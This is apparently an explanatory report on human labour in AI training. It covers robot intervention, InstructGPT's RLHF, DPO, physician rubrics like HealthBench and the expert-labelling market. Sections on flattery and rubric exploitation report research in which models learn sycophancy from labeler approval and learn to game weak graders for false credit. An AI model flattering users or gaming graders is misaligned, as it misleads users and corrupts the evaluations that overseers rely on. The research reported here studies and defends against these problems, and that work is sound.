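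More help again produced a worse driver. When GPT-4o could intervene in every episode, rewards were higher during training, but the finished policy succeeded in only 44% of tests and crashed in 56%. Pang and colleagues explain that constant intervention left the policy too little chance to explore. Intervening all the time is therefore not sensible, even when the supervisor is a program that doesn't get tired.

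GPT-4o's speed is another obstacle. It took an average of 3.72 seconds per decision, while the simulator advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds. A car travelling at 25 metres per second would cover 93 metres before the answer arrived. A simulator can pause, so the delay only slows training. Asking GPT-4o at every one of the training run's roughly 26,000 steps would take about 27 hours. A faster model could reduce the delay, but a real car would still need a separate safety system while it waited.

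### One person for several robots

Engineers can keep the human supervisor but have one person look after several robots and respond when needed. This requires a reliable way for the robots to call for help. According to Lin and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger, an imitation learning method from 2022, bases its interventions on novelty and risk. Testing for both can catch cases that either test alone would miss. A novelty test flags situations unlike those in the training data, such as an unfamiliar object on the table. A risk test flags situations in which the robot is likely to fail, such as when a familiar cup is close to the table's edge.

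Requests also have to be rare enough for one person to handle. If twelve robots each need help 14.6% of the time, as with UniIntervene, they need an average of 1.75 operators. At 4% each, one operator would be busy about half the time, but if the requests were independent, two or more robots would still need help at once about 8% of the time. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to time its requests according to its progress and the results of earlier help, but leaves competition between robots for one operator to future work.

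*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve real robots. A Floor Operator walks among the robots, resets objects and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs help. That robot stops, and a stationary Teleoperator takes control of it using a virtual reality headset. Each key press also becomes a training example for a model that predicts when a robot needs help, so the model gradually learns to do part of the Floor Operator's monitoring.

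A stopped robot arm can usually wait safely until the Teleoperator is free, but the same arrangement would be much harder to use on the road because a car can't wait safely in traffic.

HELP, developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, learns by imitating the human corrections and useful parts of the robots' own attempts. Another model cuts each recording into segments and discards those in which the robot stood idle or caused a failure. On four tasks, the robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before this training. These figures don't compare the two-person team with one operator per robot, so they don't show how much labour the arrangement saved for the same result.

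The division of labour reduces the number of skilled people required, but not the skill they need. Zhai and colleagues report that a Teleoperator, whose expertise is in using the control interface, often needs weeks or even months of training. To insert a test tube, for example, the Teleoperator has to slow down at the right moment and lift the tube high enough to clear the hole. The Floor Operator needs different knowledge, learned by watching the robots for long periods to see where they tend to fail. During resets, the Floor Operator uses this knowledge to arrange objects in the ways that cause these failures.

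### The work left for people

The table lists the main human tasks that each system still requires.

| System | What the program takes over | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSERL | Steering the arm back to a recorded path | Record one demonstration, mark two recovery points, set the thresholds, label successes and reset objects the arm can't reset itself |
| UniIntervene | Detecting stalled progress and most corrections | Supply earlier attempts and takeovers, define success, watch for danger and steer 14.6% of the time |
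| UniIntervene++ | Choosing between the policy and two helpers | Record demonstrations, build the CodePolicy, watch for danger and steer 0.8% of the time |
| LGDRL | Suggesting driving actions | Write the reward, the instructions for GPT-4o and the formula for danger; the simulator handles resets |
| HELP | Predicting some takeovers, detecting the end of a task and sorting recordings | Record the first task data, watch the robots, correct them and reset the scene |

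Resets and success labels require little skill, but they can keep a person beside the robot all day. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites research in which collecting robot data automatically still took substantial resources to ensure reliable resets, success detection and stable working conditions. Larger fleets also need more maintenance, calibration and on-site supervision. On some tasks in that research, a few extra human demonstrations improved the robot more than many extra attempts of its own.

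## InstructGPT: a language model trained on the judgements of contract labelers

A program can check whether a robot has pushed a plug into its socket, but no simple test shows whether a summary is fair or a reply answers the question, so OpenAI relied on people's judgements to train its language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contract labelers taught the company's GPT-3 model to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. That model is long out of date, but its training method, RLHF, spread quickly. By 2023, the method was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

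A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token on web pages, so it often continued a request instead of fulfilling it. When someone asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT started telling the story.

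### From robot clips to summaries

OpenAI had already adapted the 2017 robotics method to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labelers to read Reddit posts and pick the better of two summaries. The team used these choices to train a reward model for a language model that wrote summaries.

Labelers spent thousands of hours on the 64,832 comparisons. Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken nearly two minutes, compared with a few seconds for a pair of robot clips. The labelers had more to read, and the researchers also made them work carefully. Before seeing the post, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, showed labelers where they disagreed with other labelers,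 and dismissed the weakest performers. They did this because labelers in an earlier project had rewarded summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

On a sample of pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the difficulty of the choice, and more skilled labelers might not have removed it. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per pair to cover more pairs.

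Labelers preferred the summaries of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries 43% of the time. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered the preference by only about 5 percentage points.

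Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, compared with 1.8% for doubling the size of the network. The researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality written summaries, so their experiment doesn't show whether labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them.

### The three stages of training

InstructGPT used the same approach for almost any request that a customer might type:

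1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. This is behaviour cloning with text.
2. **Reward modelling.** The model produced several answers to each prompt, and a labeler ranked them. A second network learned to give higher scores to the answers that labelers ranked higher.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and PPO, the standard algorithm already used for simulated cars, adjusted the model to earn higher scores.

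| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward modelling | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing new |

Labelers had to write the first prompts because few customers were giving GPT-3 direct instructions. They wrote fewer than the reported 11,295, since the researchers built several training examples from one instruction by attaching different worked examples to it. The customer prompts came from a web page where people could try early versions of InstructGPT.

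In the third stage, the model generated about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt, and the reward model scored them all. Most of the labelers' rankings compared answers from the supervised fine-tuned model, and some compared answers from versions already trained with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep repeating the second and third stages, so that labelers judge the kinds of answer the improved model gives.

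### Thirty-six pairs from one ranking

A ranking gives the reward model more to learn from than a single choice. If a labeler ranks nine answers, the best beats eight others, the second beats seven, and so on:

8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 36 pairs

Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers removed ties. Some of these pairs are redundant, because if answer A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. A person could sort nine answers with 19 well-chosen comparisons, so the 36 pairs contain far less information than 36 separate judgements.

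The overlap also meant that when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each answer could appear in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model began to memorise the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They used the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the pairs.

Before ranking the answers to a prompt, labelers gave each one a mark from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues do not report the total hours. If each prompt took ten minutes, the rankings would have required about 5,500 hours, or three and a half full-time weeks for each of 40 people.

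### Reward with a penalty for drifting

In the third stage, training maximises

average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x))] + w × average of ln π(pretraining text)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **r(x, y)** is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.
- **π(y | x)** is the probability that the current model gives this answer, and **π_start(y | x)** is the probability under the model from which reinforcement learning began. The logarithm of their ratio grows as the current model comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely give. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.
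- **β** sets the strength of this penalty. InstructGPT used 0.02.
- The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training, with weight **w**. (Ouyang and colleagues write γ instead of w, but it is not a discount factor.)

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and training has made each of them 1.5 times as likely as before. The logarithm of the ratio is 100 × ln 1.5 = 40.5, and the penalty is 0.02 × 40.5 = 0.81. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.81.

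Without a penalty, the model can learn to produce answers that score highly for bad reasons. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisers with penalties of different strengths. As a summariser moved away from its starting point, labelers at first liked its summaries better. With further training, the predicted quality kept rising but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model gave high scores to summaries that people disliked. As with the robots, its scores became unreliable for output unlike anything people had judged.

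Training on preferences also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The last term addresses this side effect by mixing in the original training text, which reversed much of the decline. When β was raised instead, the reward fell substantially and the scores on two reading tests never fully recovered.

### Forty selected labelers

OpenAI hired the labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. To screen candidates, the researchers asked them to flag sensitive passages, such as violent or political ones, and to rank several answers by quality. On both tasks, the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, for which the researchers wanted an average mark of about 6 out of 7. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural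 groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

None of these tests covered medicine, law or programming. The people who passed received training and detailed written instructions, and had their questions answered in a chat room. In the terms used for robots, they resembled trained interface users more than subject specialists.

The labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, where random choices between two answers would give 50%. A second group, who had not been screened and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not visibly improve consistency, though its main purpose was to find people who could handle sensitive material. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because two people can share the same misconception.

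### Why people preferred the smaller model

Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with a carefully written introduction and examples of how to follow instructions, so part of the original gap came from GPT-3 failing to identify what the user wanted.

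Each stage contributed. The largest InstructGPT beat a model of the same size that had only imitated written answers in about 73% of comparisons. The full training was also cheap in computing terms. Reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 needed to train GPT-3 in the first place. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.)

People preferred the small model because it did what they asked, and GPT-3 frequently didn't. This was a large improvement that ordinary readers could easily see, but it does not mean that the small model knew more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their size.

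### Whose preferences the model learned

The labelers' judgements also decided the main test results, so the researchers needed to know whether other people would agree. The second group of labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first. The researchers also divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of people in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of the omitted group 69.6% of the time, so they had learned more than the habits of particular individuals.

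But the second group came from the same two companies, so its judgements could show little about how users in general, or physicians, would judge the answers. Nineteen labelers completed a survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, Americans 17%, and three-quarters of the respondents were under 35. Most had a degree, but none had a doctorate.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they influenced the model themselves. They wrote the instructions, settled difficult cases and selected labelers partly for agreeing with them. During training they told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness, but they reversed this order for the final evaluation. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model through the prompts they sent, and the company had started its customer waiting list with its own employees. Casper and colleagues suggest that selecting people who agree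 with researchers may have contributed to the political bias that others measured in ChatGPT after RLHF, though they say the exact cause is unclear.

### What ordinary labelers can and cannot judge

A careful reader can see whether an answer stays within two paragraphs, uses a polite tone or addresses the question. The reader can also check for invented details if the source text is provided. On tasks with a source text, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The customers' prompts suited lay judges fairly well, since nearly half were requests to write something and only 12.4% were open factual questions.

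A labeler can tell that an answer about a medicine is clear and friendly without knowing whether the dose is safe. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. This avoids bad labels, but the reward model then has to score answers to the skipped kinds of task by generalizing from easier ones. In one of the paper's examples, InstructGPT explains a short program fluently but, as the researchers admit, not quite correctly. A labeler who can't program would probably still prefer that explanation to GPT-3's reply, which was a list of multiple-choice options.

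Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In work by Perry and colleagues, people also missed security flaws that coding assistants had introduced. Casper and colleagues distinguish such failures from carelessness, which better pay, instructions and checking can reduce. They regard the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF.

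Even tone can require training to judge well. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with experts in empathic communication. Their agreement had a median kappa of only 0.33, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the crowd gave higher average marks on 18 of 21 measures. The experts were applying specific theories of empathy, so some of the gap may reflect different standards. Still, a company that wants its chatbot to comfort people the way a trained counsellor does can't assume that lay ratings are good enough.

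Asking people whether they are experts is also not enough. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English scored 68.5% and those who did not scored 69.0%, while local students with relevant expertise scored 80.8%. The recruitment site's description of "English language" expertise probably did not make clear that the researchers wanted people who had studied linguistics.

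### How approval can teach flattery

The reward model learns what labelers approve of, which can differ from what is true or useful. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to reward answers that expressed uncertainty, and they suspect this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. Its answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict the result.

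A more serious version is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing comparison data, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes ranked a convincing, flattering answer above a correct one.

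A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. If the pretraining term is left out, the model that maximises the training objective gives each answer the probability

π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model is equally likely to agree or to correct it. Labelers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is then ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 higher. With β = 0.02, the best policy makes agreement exp(0.20 / 0.02), or about 22,000, times as likely as correction. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but a slight majority among labelers can become near certainty in the model.

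By the same arithmetic, the model would learn to give the correction if 55% of labelers chose it. It learns to flatter only where labelers prefer flattery on balance, or where the reward model, an imperfect copy of their judgements, scores flattery higher. This is most likely when the correct answer is hard to check, so subject knowledge would help, although specialists can also prefer answers that agree with them.

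Experiments support part of this account. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers. Correctness rose, but human approval increased only slightly or fell, partly because the explanations were unconvincing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text mostly didn't drop a stated answer when the user objected, whereas every version with further training did. That further training includes both imitating written answers and learning from preferences, so this contrast alone doesn't show which is responsible.

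*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise describes the earlier evidence for a causal role as mostly observational. Measuring sycophancy is also a problem. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five ways of defining it in experiments, and no research that tested whether people perceive the answers as flattering. Users can notice extreme cases. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

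### Direct preference optimisation

InstructGPT's training uses several large networks at once: the model, a copy of the model as it was before this training, a reward model and a value function. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to train on the same kind of comparisons with only the model and the copy.

Their method, DPO, turns the formula for the best policy around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

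r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is almost impossible to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. The language model can therefore learn directly from each pair by minimising

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(preferred) / π_start(preferred)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π_start(rejected)])

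Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer three times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, the difference is 0.1 × (ln 3 − ln 0.5) = 0.18, and the loss falls to 0.61. If the difference were −0.18 instead, the loss would be 0.79 and the next update would be larger. Predictive Preference Learning later used almost the same loss for simulated cars, but without the starting model.

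Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and writing single replies in dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is much simpler to run, and developers can reuse public sets of comparisons.

DPO saves computing and engineering work, but someone still has to judge every pair. InstructGPT's reward model could score 256,000 new answers without further human work, whereas standard DPO learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, which may not cover the improved model's new mistakes. DPO is just as vulnerable to poor judgement. If a labeler picks a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, training makes the wrong answer more likely.

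## Physicians and other specialists who write grading criteria for language models

OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to skip questions they could not judge. This worked well enough while customers mostly wanted help with writing, but it does not work for a developer whose model has to give medical or legal advice.

A comparison by someone who can't check the answers carries almost no information. If a judge picks the better of two answers with probability p, each choice supplies this many bits:

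1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A comparison supplies 1 bit of information if the judge is always right and 0 if the judge guesses. If a general labeler picks the medically better answer 55% of the time and a physician picks it 75% of the time, the labeler supplies 0.007 bits per comparison and the physician 0.19. It therefore takes about 26 of the labeler's comparisons to match one of the physician's. This estimate assumes that the labeler's mistakes are random. If the labeler always picks the longer answer, more comparisons won't help.

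Reward models can inherit this weakness. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, assembled 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, in many of which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Three reward models that give each answer a single score picked the better one in 47% to 50% of pairs, no better than chance.

Developers therefore began paying specialists to write rubrics. For each question, a specialist lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, and a language model can then check any number of answers against the list.

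### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries were involved. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or a health professional, and the model writes the reply.

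The physicians gave every criterion between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one that awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another takes away 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is

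points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

In the following example, a user has missed a dose of warfarin and asks what to do. Only the last criterion comes from HealthBench.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user not to double the next dose | +9 | Met | Not met |
| Advises the user to contact their clinic or pharmacist | +6 | Not met | Met |
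| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 14/20 = 0.70 | 3/20 = 0.15 |

A labeler without medical knowledge might well prefer answer B, which offers a definite plan and someone to call.

A model's overall HealthBench score is its average over all conversations, with a floor of zero, so it can hide dangerous answers. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and graded the AI-written summaries that appeared above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained one.

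### How far physicians agree

The model grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. On a sample of 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues confirmed OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1's macro-F1 score for agreement with physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. A macro-F1 of 1 means perfect agreement.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had pairs of physicians judge whether answers met the criteria. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements. InstructGPT's labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Neither figure is very high, although the two tasks are too different for a close comparison. Specialist knowledge helps people notice a wrong dose, but it doesn't remove disagreement about whether an explanation is complete enough.

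Medical expertise is also partly local, so a physician's criteria may assume an emergency number, a treatment guideline or a drug formula that doesn't apply abroad. Where the Japanese version of a criterion differed from a plain translation, the verdict on the same answer changed in 17.7% of cases, compared with 7.3% when the same criterion was graded twice.

OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, not to train them. In April 2026, it added HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's claim that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI made both the test and the model, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it holds, copying physicians' answers would be a poor way to improve such a model, but physicians might still spot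 its mistakes.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training. The team, from the data company Scale AI, started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A grader, GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer against the question's rubric.
3. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each score with the average of the 16. It makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

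In one version, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, which the model meets by avoiding a mistake, have a weight of 0.9.

One of the medical questions concerns a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because a rapid correction can cause harm. Suppose the model applies the formula correctly, shows its working, uses the patient's data and then recommends the full 780. A lenient grader could award 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4 points out of 5.3, a reward of 0.45. If the 16 answers average 0.3, training makes this dangerous answer more likely, because its points on other criteria outweigh its failure on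 the rubric's criterion for the safe dose.

In another version, the grader uses the rubric to give the whole answer a single score from 1 to 10. This version worked better overall, and it produced all the rubric results in the next table. The models were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
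| The grader's overall mark, without guidance | 23.9% |
| The grader's mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert answers were much more useful as a source of criteria than as text to copy. The physicians' rubrics and those derived from reference answers did about equally well, so physicians may not need to write criteria if they supply or approve a good answer. Rubrics that a model wrote without such an answer scored about 8 points above the unguided mark, but about 4 points below those written from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed marking against a reference, but the difference in this table is only 0.3 points.

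Their claimed improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench is relative to the overall score without guidance. It also depends on GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers in both training and the final test. A model could learn to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, and so do well on the test, without giving better medical advice.

Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. A language model had written these rubrics, so importance labels and pitfalls written by physicians might be more useful.

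### A smaller set of expert rubrics

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, report stronger results from fewer examples. They work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The tasks in the paper are mostly business writing, scheduling and similar office work, and each has 10 to 40 criteria.

One expert wrote each task, a reference answer and the rubric, and a second expert reviewed them. If the two disagreed, a senior reviewer decided. The authors also tested every criterion on the model that would apply it, by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changed and checking that the model's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the model counted the words "his heart" as a violation, so the author had to define alliteration more precisely.

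Training on about 900 tasks raised the share of criteria that a small model, Qwen3-4B, met on unseen tasks from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times as large reached 73.9% without this training. The small model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two outside tests with other graders, which is better evidence than its score on Surge's own tasks. But these gains come from one training run, and the team did not train the same model on model-written rubrics for comparison.

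### Can models write the criteria?

Zhang and colleagues found that, on their difficult pairs of answers, model judges using their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58% of the time. The same judges did about 27 points better with rubrics written by human experts. Adding more model-written criteria helped less and less, so the problem seems to be what the models leave out. For example, if someone asks for a walking tour for elderly people, a human expert will include rest stops in the rubric even though the request doesn't mention them.

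Models do better at setting criteria for some kinds of writing. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a language model scored 0.864 when it revised its text using criteria from a small model trained to produce them, and 0.838 when it used human-curated criteria. Models may learn taste in writing from examples more easily than they learn the safe dose of a drug.

Language models are useful for drafting criteria when experts have already decided what matters. For the Japanese version of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 searched the web and proposed changes to the physicians' original criteria. Japanese specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then approved 93.6% of the results without changes. Specialists still had to read every criterion, and seeing a plausible draft may have made them less critical. The high acceptance rate also depended heavily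 on the physicians' original criteria.

### How models exploit a rubric

A model can raise its score by misleading the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another Scale AI team, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), measured how often this happened on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they used three stronger models to check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

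With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of new medical credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%. "Rubrics as Rewards" also used GPT-4o-mini as its grader, so some of its gains may consist of false credits.

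The graders often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a simple test for such mistakes. When the passage that should have earned a point is deleted and the answer is graded again, the answer sometimes still gets the point.

A better grader can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three strong models as judges to compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

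The rubrics probably encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for including specified content. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't anticipate every false or irrelevant statement, so a model that keeps adding material will gain points. Software generated these rubrics, but HealthBench's physicians also put 76.1% of the weight on content that should be present. Language models were used to judge the answers and rated the originals higher, so physicians might see the trade-off differently.

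Researchers have proposed several defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each training step, so the list varies between steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. If specialists have to make these repairs, each rubric takes up more of their time than the writing alone.

### What an hour of expert time buys

Once a rubric exists, grading with it is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run with about 320 prompts and an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria for each. The model being trained wrote eight answers to every prompt in each of five passes through the data, so each rubric was used to grade 40 answers. The grading model cost about $12 for the whole run, or about a tenth of a cent per answer.

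Expert labour is the expensive part of writing grading criteria. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) describes contractors who spent several hours on each task, writing a question, an ideal answer and the grading criteria. They worked for Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers and advertises average pay of $111 an hour. At that rate, a three-hour task costs $333 and a thousand such tasks cost $333,000, excluding review.

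In the same three hours, an expert who needed ten minutes per pair could make 18 comparisons. The rubric would produce about 300 verdicts in a run like the one above, and further attempts would cost almost nothing. This is a large advantage, but the ratio of 300 to 18 exaggerates it for two reasons:

- **The verdicts overlap.** They all concern one question, so later ones teach the model less. In the $12 run, the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass, then fell.
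- **Comparisons are reusable too.** A reward model trained on them, like InstructGPT's, can score answers to new questions, whereas a rubric for one question is usually useless for another.

None of these studies gave the same experts equal time to write rubrics and to make comparisons. Rubrics probably make better use of specialists when the model can attempt a question many times and the grader is reliable, but how much of their time this saves is unknown.

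Rubrics also become less useful as models improve. If all 16 answers to a question receive the same score, GRPO does not favour any of them. Surge's task writers therefore design tasks that current models sometimes get right. In June 2026, the best model on the company's public leaderboard met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks, but once models can do nearly all of them, developers will need harder ones. Such tasks are increasingly difficult to write. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI. He writes problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, and ChatGPT answers them in half an hour.

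### The market in late 2026

InstructGPT needed about 40 labelers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reported in January 2026 that one company, Mercor, had hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and it recruits dermatologists, investment bankers, astronomers and poets. By October 2026, the company said that about 30,000 professionals were working on its platform each week.

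Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Dagens PS, drawing on the magazine Fast Company, reported in September 2026 that Surge had passed $1 billion in revenue and had hundreds of thousands of gig workers. LinkedIn began testing its own marketplace for this work in the spring of 2026.

According to 凤凰网, developers have spent billions of dollars in total on criteria written by professionals. To give some idea of the current rate, Mercor says it pays experts more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. At $111 an hour, that pays for about 36,000 hours of work a day. This is roughly eight hours a week for each of 30,000 people, so for most of them it is probably a part-time job. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the rates on offer suggest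 that some specialists are scarce.

The table combines the pay figures in Dagens PS with later ones from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and *The AI Training Rate Card* from the job-listing site AITraining.jobs. The first four rows rely on Mercor's advertisements and its own survey of industry pay.

| Work | Hourly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Simple labelling tasks | $12 to $25 | September 2026 |
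| Average AI trainer | $31 | September 2026 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60 to $150 | September 2026 |
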